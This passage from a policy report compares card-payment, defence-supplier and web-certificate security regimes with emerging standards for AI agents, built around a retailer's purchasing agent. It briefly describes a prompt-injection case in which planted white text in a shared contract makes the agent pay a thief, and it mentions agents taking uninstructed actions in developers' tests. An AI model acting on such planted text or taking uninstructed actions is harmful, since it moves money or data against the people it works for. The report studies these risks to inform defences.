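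SP 800-171 includes most of the controls that agents need. It requires companies to identify users and the processes that act for them, which would include agents. It also requires least privilege, multi-factor authentication, controls on where information flows, and logs that trace actions to individual users, but it sets no fixed period for keeping those logs. In The Cyber AB's experience, multi-factor authentication, least privilege, logging and promptly fixing known flaws reduced risk most, while writing policies and plans for the assessors took a lot of work and reduced it least.

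The Cyber AB complains that contractors must decide for themselves whether an outside provider counts as a cloud service. If it does, it needs a separate government authorisation or proof of equivalent security. A contractor that uses an agent on vendor A's platform would have to make that decision for vendor A, and perhaps for the model's developer as well.

### Too few assessors, and a suspended rollout

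The programme became part of contracts on 10 November 2025, starting with self-assessments. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later. The department had estimated in its rule-making that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment. Assessing each every three years means about 25,500 assessments a year.

GAO reported 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025, and The Cyber AB counted more than 110 by August 2026. With 110 firms, each would have to complete about 230 assessments a year, or more than four a week. Experts cited in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) say the programme needs thousands of assessors. Only about 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates by August. The Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028, assuming steady growth.

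Adding assessors quickly also risks authorising unqualified ones. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process for verifying that The Cyber AB authorised only qualified firms.

GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not planned for a shortage of assessors. Officials had thought they could issue waivers, but GAO said waivers would not fix the cause and, if frequent, could undermine the programme. On 13 July the department suspended the outside assessments. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were too few assessors for the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The department gave cost as its main reason. GAO reports official estimates of 4,042 to 117,768 dollars per assessment, depending on its type, and the controls themselves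 can cost far more. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than 7 billion dollars.

The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses and met the same 110 requirements. That shows a small security company can meet them, but a small machine shop has less security expertise and probably finds it much harder.

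Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes a companion memo to the suspension that tells officials to remove Level 3 and third-party Level 2 requirements from new solicitations, and from existing contracts when they are next modified. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) states that contractors and subcontractors must still protect the information, and that the department will rely on self-assessments and selected government checks in the meantime. The department has therefore returned, for now, to much the same method that its own inspectors found inadequate in 2019.

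A task force had 60 days to review the programme. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that it received more than 1,100 responses. Davies said that over half favoured the pause, which is unsurprising because many respondents would have had to pay for assessments. His better argument was that an assessment describes security at one moment, while security changes all the time. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). In December an assessment firm in Florida sued the department, claiming that it had bypassed public rule-making (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

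Most contractors surveyed by Redspin, an assessment firm, were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. They may expect the requirement to return or want the certificate to reassure larger contractors.

### How browsers enforce rules by refusing certificates

When the purchasing manager opens vendor D's website, the site presents a certificate that ties its address to a public key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. The browser has a list of authorities it trusts. If the certificate comes from anyone else, the browser shows a full-page warning, and most visitors leave. Ordinary websites therefore have no reason to buy certificates from an authority that has been removed from the list.

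Certificate authorities and browser makers have met in the CA/Browser Forum since 2005 and vote there on common rules. Each browser maker can also add its own rules, which gives the browser makers the real power. In 2019, the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of certificates from about 27 months to 13. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and the industry complied. In 2025, the forum agreed to lower the limit in stages, starting with 200 days in March 2026 and reaching 47 days in March 2029.

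Before a certificate authority signs a certificate for vendor D's address, it must verify that the applicant controls the address and check whether vendor D has published a record naming the authorities allowed to issue its certificates. The authority's staff must use multi-factor authentication, its most important keys must stay isolated from ordinary networks, and it must keep its audit logs for at least two years. Auditors check all this every year. Authorities must also report their mistakes in public, where browser makers and anyone else can question them.

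### DigiNotar and the public logs

Passing audits did not prevent a breach at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In the summer of 2011, attackers broke in and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public or the browser makers. The fraud came to light in late August because Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys, warned a user in Iran.

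The security company Fox-IT investigated and found failures in all four areas that matter for agents. DigiNotar's certificate servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one stolen username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak. The servers were in a physically secure room, but attackers could reach them from the office network. DigiNotar kept no secure central log. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar for its own websites, had to replace the certificates in a hurry.

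Only luck exposed this fraud, since Chrome had such a list for very few sites besides Google's. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, under which every certificate goes into public logs built as Merkle trees:

1. Vendor D requests a certificate, and the authority checks that vendor D controls the address.
2. The authority sends a nearly finished version of the certificate to several public logs.
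3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
4. The authority adds the timestamps to the finished certificate.
5. The manager's browser checks that the certificate has enough timestamps from logs it recognises. If not, it refuses the connection.
6. Vendor D watches the logs for its own address and reports any certificate it did not request.

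Chrome has required this for all new certificates since April 2018, Apple since October 2018 and Firefox since early 2025. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it can hardly keep that certificate secret and still have browsers accept it.

Public logs reveal wrongly issued certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare's alerts missed them, and an outsider reported them in September 2025. Chrome, Firefox and Safari had never trusted Fina, so the danger was limited to software that relied on Microsoft's list of trusted authorities.

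### When browsers distrusted large authorities

DigiNotar was small enough to cut off overnight, but Symantec was too large because it had issued about 30% of valid certificates in 2015. That September, Google found in the public logs that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec called it a test and at first counted 23 such certificates. Google then found more in the logs, and Symantec raised its count to well over 2,000. In January 2017, an independent researcher found another batch in the logs.

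Google then announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018, which gave websites more than a year to find a replacement. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the company.

Entrust lost its trusted status in Chrome over a failure that looks much less serious. In March 2024 it discovered that about 26,000 certificates lacked a required piece of information. The omission endangered nobody, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within days, and it delayed because replacing them would inconvenience its customers. Google cited this delay and years of unkept promises when it announced in June that Chrome would reject Entrust's new certificates from November. Certificates with earlier log timestamps kept working until they expired. Entrust could not backdate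 new ones to avoid the cut-off, because the timestamps came from the logs. It later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

These cases make the threat of distrust credible, in large part because browser makers can remove trust gradually. If Google had had to block every Symantec customer at once, it might not have acted at all. The arrangement leaves a lot of power with a few browser makers, which also run websites and sell services. Open discussion of incidents limits that power somewhat, since a browser maker has to defend its decision against evidence that everyone can read.

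### Conditions for success

| | Payment cards (PCI DSS) | US defence suppliers (CMMC) | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Card networks merged their rules in 2004 | A 2019 audit found false assurance | Industry forum from 2005; public logs after DigiNotar |
| **Who writes the rules** | A council founded by five card networks | NIST writes the controls; the department sets the levels | The forum, plus each browser maker |
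| **Identity** | Separate user identities and multi-factor authentication | The same, plus processes that act for users | Proof of control over a web address |
| **Permissions** | Limited to what the job needs | Least privilege | Owners can name permitted authorities |
| **Separation** | Optional, but reduces the assessment | Controls on information flow | Isolated signing keys |
| **Logs** | 12 months, three at hand | Traceable to users; no fixed period | Two years of internal logs, plus public ones |
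| **Who checks** | Outside assessors for large companies; questionnaires for most | Mainly the companies themselves since July 2026 | Annual auditors, browsers and the public |
| **Cost of failure** | Penalties, or loss of card payments | Loss of contracts, or a fraud claim | Loss of nearly all customers |
| **Record** | Many lapses; some large breaches after passing | Outsiders find more gaps; effect on breaches unknown | Several large authorities removed |

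The web-certificate regime has the best record of the three, partly because its rules are strict. Browsers also check every certificate automatically each time they connect, and anyone can search the certificate logs for mistakes. Browser makers can stop trusting any one certificate authority because its competitors sell nearly the same product.

The defence department is less free to drop its suppliers. It may have only a few sources for a part, and when the rules threatened to drive small companies away, the department backed down. It had also made the check compulsory before it had enough people to carry it out. Card networks need shops too, but they can charge penalties without expelling anyone. PCI DSS works best where a company can keep card numbers out of most of its systems, which leaves fewer systems to protect.

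### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

No company or agency controls who can join an agent chain. The retailer can connect its agent to vendor C over an open protocol without anyone's approval, and if one platform imposes strict rules, the retailer can move to another. A card network could penalise vendor D for mishandling card numbers, but it has no power over vendor B's file store or vendor C's quotes.

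Agent standards also have no single, narrow type of data to protect. Card numbers have a recognisable format, so software can search for them and a company can confine them to 20 servers. The purchasing agent reads contracts, prices and messages, any of which could contain secrets or planted instructions. Narrowing the scope of the assessment would often mean limiting what the agent can do.

A system may change soon after an assessor examines it. This happens with ordinary systems too, as Target found, but usually only after somebody alters the network. An agent can behave differently after a model update that the retailer never hears about, or after reading one line of white text. An annual PCI assessment, let alone a CMMC assessment every three years, would miss such changes. The rules also change slowly. NIST replaced its 110 requirements with a new revision in May 2024, and more than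 two years later the department still uses the old one.

PCI DSS and CMMC assume that a company knows its suppliers before it shares anything with them, so it has time to sign contracts, check their security certification and decide what each may see. A retailer's agent looking for a better price might find a new pricing agent and send it a request within seconds, and that agent might call others that the retailer has never heard of. Of the three regimes, only web certificates work at that speed, because the browser checks the site's signed certificate as it connects. But the certificate proves only control of a web address, and a thief can get a valid one for their own website.

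## What do the current standards for agents cover, and who would enforce them?

As of December 2026, most agent standards are advice or unfinished drafts, and a vendor can usually ignore them without losing a sale. The main exceptions are protocol rules, some of which a product must follow to connect at all, and a few laws written with other software in mind. No company has the power over agents that browser makers have over certificate authorities.

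### NIST's initiative and a profile that has not appeared

In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026), NIST says it will help industry write standards and support US leadership in international standards bodies. It will also encourage open protocols and research agents' security and identity. None of this is binding. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" and security evaluations that buyers could use to compare products. Those evaluations could be more useful to the retailer than another set of guidelines, because the retailer has no good way to compare vendor A with its competitors.

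The centre that runs the initiative has since changed its name. An executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so recent US documents use SI for the same systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as helping industry develop voluntary standards and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre is therefore unlikely to propose penalties for American vendors.

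Meta Intelligence, a technology website, reported that NIST would publish an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026, with MCP and A2A as its baselines. A profile picks options from existing standards so that products that follow it work together, which is close to what the retailer needs. No such profile had appeared by 5 December. NIST may never have planned one for that date, since neither its launch announcement nor its page on the initiative mentions a profile. Another reason to doubt the report is that Meta Intelligence lists different pillars from the ones NIST announced.

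### Control overlays for agents

US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to their own systems, and cloud companies that sell to them face requirements drawn from it. But its controls are general. The least-privilege control, for example, limits users, and the processes that act for them, to the access their tasks need. Vendor D would have to work out for itself what that means for an agent whose next step depends on what it has just read.

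An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. An agent overlay could, for example, turn the general control on least privilege into a rule that an agent's permission to make a payment must name the payee.

NIST proposed five control overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the two agent overlays were still only proposed use cases in early December 2026. NIST's most advanced work was an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as a model that estimates credit risk. Starting with a better-understood technology is sensible, but it leaves agencies that are buying agents now with only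 the general SP 800-53 catalogue.

### Which agents NIST's identity project leaves for later

NIST's identity project is more relevant to the shelving purchase. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists five areas of interest: identification, authorization, delegation by users, logging, and the origin of prompts and data. It does not list workload separation. Work on the origin of prompts and data could help against the white text, because a policy could treat an account number from a shared contract differently from one in the retailer's own records.

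The first phase covers agents inside an enterprise, where an organisation has more control over them and can see more of what they do. The three suggested use cases are agents that help staff with everyday work, agents that analyse security information, and agents that write and deploy software. The paper leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources" and says only that later phases could cover public-facing agents or agents belonging to individuals.

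This would help the retailer register its purchasing agent and control what it does on the retailer's own systems. But the purchasing agent is external to vendor D, and vendor C's pricing agent is external to the retailer. The paper doesn't define "untrusted", so it is unclear whether a signed supply contract would bring these agents into scope, and two agents that find each other during a task have no contract.

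The restriction suits a laboratory project that builds working examples from commercial products, since NIST can configure everything inside one imaginary enterprise. Companies would still get tested settings to copy. But attackers used tokens stolen from Drift and Context.ai to get into other companies' systems, and a demonstration inside one enterprise may show little about how to prevent that.

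In a comment on NIST's August post, someone from the security company Hushmesh argues that agents working across company boundaries need a new foundation. An agent's trustworthiness depends on its operator's staff, keys, infrastructure and policy systems, and these dependencies add up as agents from different companies work together. Vendor D would rely on vendor A's administrators, and perhaps on vendor C's, with no way to check either. Hushmesh is working on its own solution, so it has an interest in the argument, but it is right about what vendor D cannot check.

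The concept paper has drawn more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk for 10 November. The demonstration project is still described there as "planned". By mid-November, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST had released a summary of the comments and was accepting more on a rolling basis, but had not yet released the draft project description, which would settle the scope.

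### What counts as an incident

The US agencies moved faster on incidents, after the summer's test failures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October, lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, verifying containment before restarting an agent, and notifying affected parties and the government. Notifying affected parties matters because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its test incidents had not noticed anything themselves.

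The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. For an event to count as a "control incident", an agent must take significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. The shelving theft would instead be an ordinary cyberattack, because the thief used white text to direct the payment. This distinction is useful to researchers who want to know whether agents misbehave unprompted, but less useful to vendor D, which sees the same unexplained payment either way and may not learn the cause for weeks.

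NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. Areas for future work include collecting evidence and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. A separate NIST draft (2026) classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them, and is open for comment until 18 December. Shared names for attacks would help vendors exchange warnings, but they don't specify what a vendor should build.

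### The advice of six cyber agencies

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and five foreign partner agencies published guidance that covers all four areas. The guidance, the most cautious of these documents, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. For repetitive work, it suggests that organisations consider whether a less risky solution would work, or whether the task is needed at all.

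Taken literally, this advice would rule out the purchasing agent. A confidential supply contract is sensitive, even though spending up to 5,000 dollars at a time may be low-risk for a large retailer. The retailer could follow the advice by letting the agent compare prices and having a person read the contract and place the order, but that would use up most of the time it hoped to save.

The guidance also warns that the "immaturity of relevant standards" adds to the risk. The agencies cannot require private companies to follow the guidance. Still, six agencies from five countries agree on the text, so an auditor or court could use it as evidence of what a careful company should have known by mid-2026.

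### Industry groups and protocols

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group hosted by the standards body OASIS, published version 1.0 of its identity and access paper on 20 March 2026. The coalition's members include large AI developers and cloud companies, so the paper's advice on signed manifests and registries may reach products sooner than advice in a government document would. But members do not have to follow the paper's recommendations.

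OWASP's open standard for observing and controlling agents is more technical. Under it, agent software lists the agent's components in a bill of materials, reports each step in a common format, and can pause so that outside software can allow, change or block the step. Vendor A could use this to let a customer's policy engine inspect a payment before it leaves the platform, but OWASP cannot force vendor A to do so.

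The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and Anthropic handed MCP over to it. The new foundation is neutral, but its backers include large companies that build agent platforms, such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so MCP is more likely to be adopted than any other document here. The foundation could use that position to enforce security rules as well as message formats. Under the rules for Kubernetes, another Linux Foundation project, companies can call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only after submitting passing test results. A similar mark for MCP could require tool servers to reject tokens meant for another service.

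Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless somebody renews it. A working group may adopt a draft, revise it for years and publish it as a standard. OAuth token exchange has finished this process, transaction tokens are in a working group, and several of the agent proposals are individual drafts that might never become standards. A vendor that advertises "support for an IETF draft" may mean either a working group draft or an individual one.

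The OpenID Foundation has finished AuthZEN and already runs certification for some of its older specifications. Vendors run the foundation's test software on their own products and publish the results. Brazil's open-banking rules require banks to have such certification, so a voluntary technical test can become a legal requirement even though the standards body is not a regulator.

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication than expected between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for the web. Groups with similar names often work on different problems. Flanagan also lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the ITU as working on other parts. The retailer may therefore have more trouble combining standards from eight bodies, with nobody responsible for making sure they fit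 together, than dealing with contradictions between them.

### The EU, China and Singapore

The EU has binding law but no security standard written for agents. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act apply to an agent only if it falls into one of their categories, which do not depend on how software chooses its actions. European standards bodies are writing the technical standards for the AI Act, and a vendor that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal duty it covers. ETSI, one of these bodies, published baseline security requirements in January 2026, based on a voluntary UK code, but they cover AI systems in general.

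China can make a technical standard compulsory much faster. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard has required companies to label AI-generated content, including with hidden data in the file identifying the company that produced the content. Platforms that spread the content have to check for this data and add their own. The standard covers images, text and recordings, not agents' payments or file requests. But it shows that a government can impose the same traceable fields on a whole chain of vendors, and it could be adapted to agents' actions. This approach also puts privacy at risk, because the state decides which fields everyone has to fill in.

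Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Organisations that follow this voluntary framework should limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, keep people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and train its users. It is written for the organisation that deploys the agent, so it would help the retailer more than it would help vendor D decide whether to trust the retailer's platform.

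### Coverage compared

The entries for unfinished documents describe what their authors plan.

| Document | Identity | Permissions | Separation | Logs | Use between companies | Testable requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper by Booth and colleagues | Main subject | Main subject | Not an area of interest | A goal | Not for untrusted external agents | None; it asks questions |
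| NIST's agent overlays | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned | Unclear | Planned |
| Guidance by ASD's ACSC and partners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly third-party risks | No; advice |
| Coalition for Secure AI's identity paper | In detail | In detail | Little | Some | Yes, even for unfamiliar agents | No; advice |
| OWASP's agent standard | Little | Lets outside software block a step | No | In detail | Through shared formats | Yes, for formats |
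| MCP, July 2026 | Of the client software | In detail, but optional | A design principle | Trace fields only | Yes | Yes, for messages |
| IETF and OpenID specifications | In detail | In detail | No | Little | Yes | Yes, once finished |
| EU AI Act | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | High-risk systems only | Each company separately | Still in progress |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | No; advice |

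The documents that cover all four areas only give advice, and those precise enough to test cover only some of the areas. The protocol documents cover workload separation least well, probably because protocols govern messages, which don't show how a vendor runs its machines. Vendors therefore need a test or an inspection most for separation, but none of the protocols provides one.

None of the documents would require vendor D to compare the payee with an approved account. The six agencies' advice on limiting permissions suggests making this check, and AuthZEN provides a format for asking whether a payment is allowed. But vendor D could support every protocol in the table and still pay the thief.

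### Buyers, platforms and app stores

Procurement is the quickest route to enforcement, because a buyer can put requirements into its next contract. If NIST publishes its agent overlays, US agencies could copy them into their contracts, and private companies could do the same. But the White House has left software assurances to individual agencies, and the defence department has suspended its outside assessments, so vendors may face many different versions of the requirements. The retailer also has little bargaining power. It can demand logs from a small company like vendor C, but a large AI developer will offer its standard terms.

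The vendors in the chain have more power over each other. Vendor D could refuse payments from any platform that doesn't send an approved payee and a trace identifier, and vendor A would have to comply or lose the ability to pay. Payment companies have good reason to do this because fraud costs them money. Visa and Mastercard both launched schemes in 2025 that let shops recognise approved shopping agents. These schemes could add stricter security rules later, but the rules would not apply to an agent that reads contracts and never pays for anything.

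Large platforms can also check tools before listing them. Google reported that Salesforce removed Drift from its app store during the investigation of the Drift theft. This stopped new installations, but Salesforce and Salesloft had to cancel existing customers' tokens separately. Checking a tool only when it is first listed would also have missed the harmful version of postmark-mcp, which followed fifteen harmless ones. The public MCP registry requires publishers to prove that they control the domain or GitHub account in a tool's name. This makes impersonation harder but doesn't show that the code is safe.

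Users of agents can also bypass stores, because MCP lets them connect to any tool server whose address they know. A company can close this gap by requiring central approval through its identity provider, but its administrator must then vet the tools and, like a store, will have difficulty judging them from outside.

Contracts that apply at the points every transaction has to pass through look the most promising of these routes, because they need no new law and the company that sets the rule can enforce it by refusing a request. But they also favour whoever controls those points. A platform could falsely call a rival's tool insecure because it competes with the platform's own, so vendors should be able to see the reason for a refusal and contest it.

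### Certification, insurance and law

A certificate could spare vendor C from answering each customer separately. Suppose vendor C spends 20 hours a year on a security questionnaire from each of its 50 customers, or 1,000 hours in total. A 300-hour assessment would save 700 of those hours, but only if every customer accepted the certificate and stopped sending its own questions. For agents, part of the assessment should be an automatic test that runs again after each update. No scheme for agents yet combines such a test with an outside assessor across all four areas.

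Insurers could require controls in return for cover, as many cyber insurers already do with multi-factor authentication. So far, some are moving towards excluding AI risks instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* argues that insurers are already pricing the legal risk through such exclusions. It proposes adding credentials for safe behaviour to an agent's identity and making them a condition of deployment. This would give vendors a financial reason to obtain the credentials, but someone must first show that the credentials predict losses. An agent that passes a behaviour test may later be misled by a new kind of planted text. Insurers also have few claims involving agents to learn from, and victims of incidents like Drift's often stay silent.

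Insurance and contracts both need an agreed way to establish who was at fault for a loss. Kotz, presenting the comments of two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, calls for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. The groups warn that without such logs, trust in purchases by agents will erode, especially when the sums are large. In the shelving case, any of three parties could have to cover the loss. The retailer left the contract open to a guest account, vendor A's software passed it to the model, and vendor D paid an unfamiliar account. A standard that assigned each check to one of them would greatly shorten a dispute over who was at fault.

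Only the law can hold a vendor responsible when it has no contract, certificate or insurer in common with the victim. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defects. The rules protect individuals, so a shopper whose agent caused covered damage might have a claim, but the retailer would have to rely on its contracts. Laws also take years to write, and even an agreed start date can be postponed, as happened with the AI Act's logging duties when the technical standards weren't ready.

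### Should binding rules wait?

The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents need fine-grained answers from identity systems that are "still maturing". On this view, a rule written now could make companies install designs that specialists are about to replace. The foundation's response, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, asks for guidance that points companies towards emerging standards, rather than for prescriptive mandates. It also warns that burdensome requirements lead development teams to cut corners.

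The US government has taken a similar position for its own reasons. It cited the burden on companies as a reason when it withdrew the software attestation rule and when it suspended outside defence assessments. NIST's centre presents voluntary standards as a way to keep American companies in the lead.

MCP's short history supports the worry about locking in designs too early. In 2025 its rules recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which South soon called a critical security flaw. A regulator that had written those rules into law would have spread the flaw to every vendor and might still be amending the law. The July 2026 revision also removed sessions, which any logging rule written in 2025 would probably have mentioned.

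Early rules can also entrench large vendors. OpenAI or Google can send engineers to eight standards bodies and pay for every assessment, while a company of twelve people with one good pricing agent cannot. If vendor A will connect only to certified agents and certification costs as much as vendor C earns in a quarter, vendor C may have to sell itself to a larger competitor.

People on the other side of the dispute worry that vendors are meanwhile building systems that each need a separate integration, as South warned in the OpenID Foundation's own white paper. If 200 tool makers each had to support five platforms' permission formats, they would maintain 1,000 adapters in total. With a common format, each tool maker and each platform would need only one adapter, or 205 in all. NIST cited the same concern as a reason for its initiative, warning of a "fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

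Repairs also take more work as connections multiply. Drift customers with API keys, for example, each had to replace their own. NIST points out that the standards for avoiding many old identity mistakes already exist. A commenter from the security company Atsign replied that guidance won't stop these mistakes, because people choose whatever gets an agent working quickly. On this view, the remedy is to make the secure method the easiest one. Atsign sells such a product, but its point also applies to platforms, which could stop offering keys that never expire.

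The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The OpenID Foundation wants common standards, and NIST has described the drawbacks of both fragmentation and heavy regulation. They differ mainly over whether standards should be mandatory and how much harm will occur while companies choose for themselves. The six cyber agencies propose a third approach, keeping agents away from sensitive work. This would reduce the harm without writing any design into law, but the retailer's competitors may use agents for that work anyway.

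There is a strong case for delaying rules on the parts that specialists are still redesigning, such as chains of delegation that cross several companies, but a weak case for delaying rules on old problems that already have solutions. For example, a ban on permanent keys shared between agents would not have become outdated in July, and it would cost a small vendor much less than cleaning up after a theft. The burden on small vendors also depends partly on who does the work. If platforms supplied short-lived credentials and a free test program, vendor C could meet a rule without hiring a compliance department.
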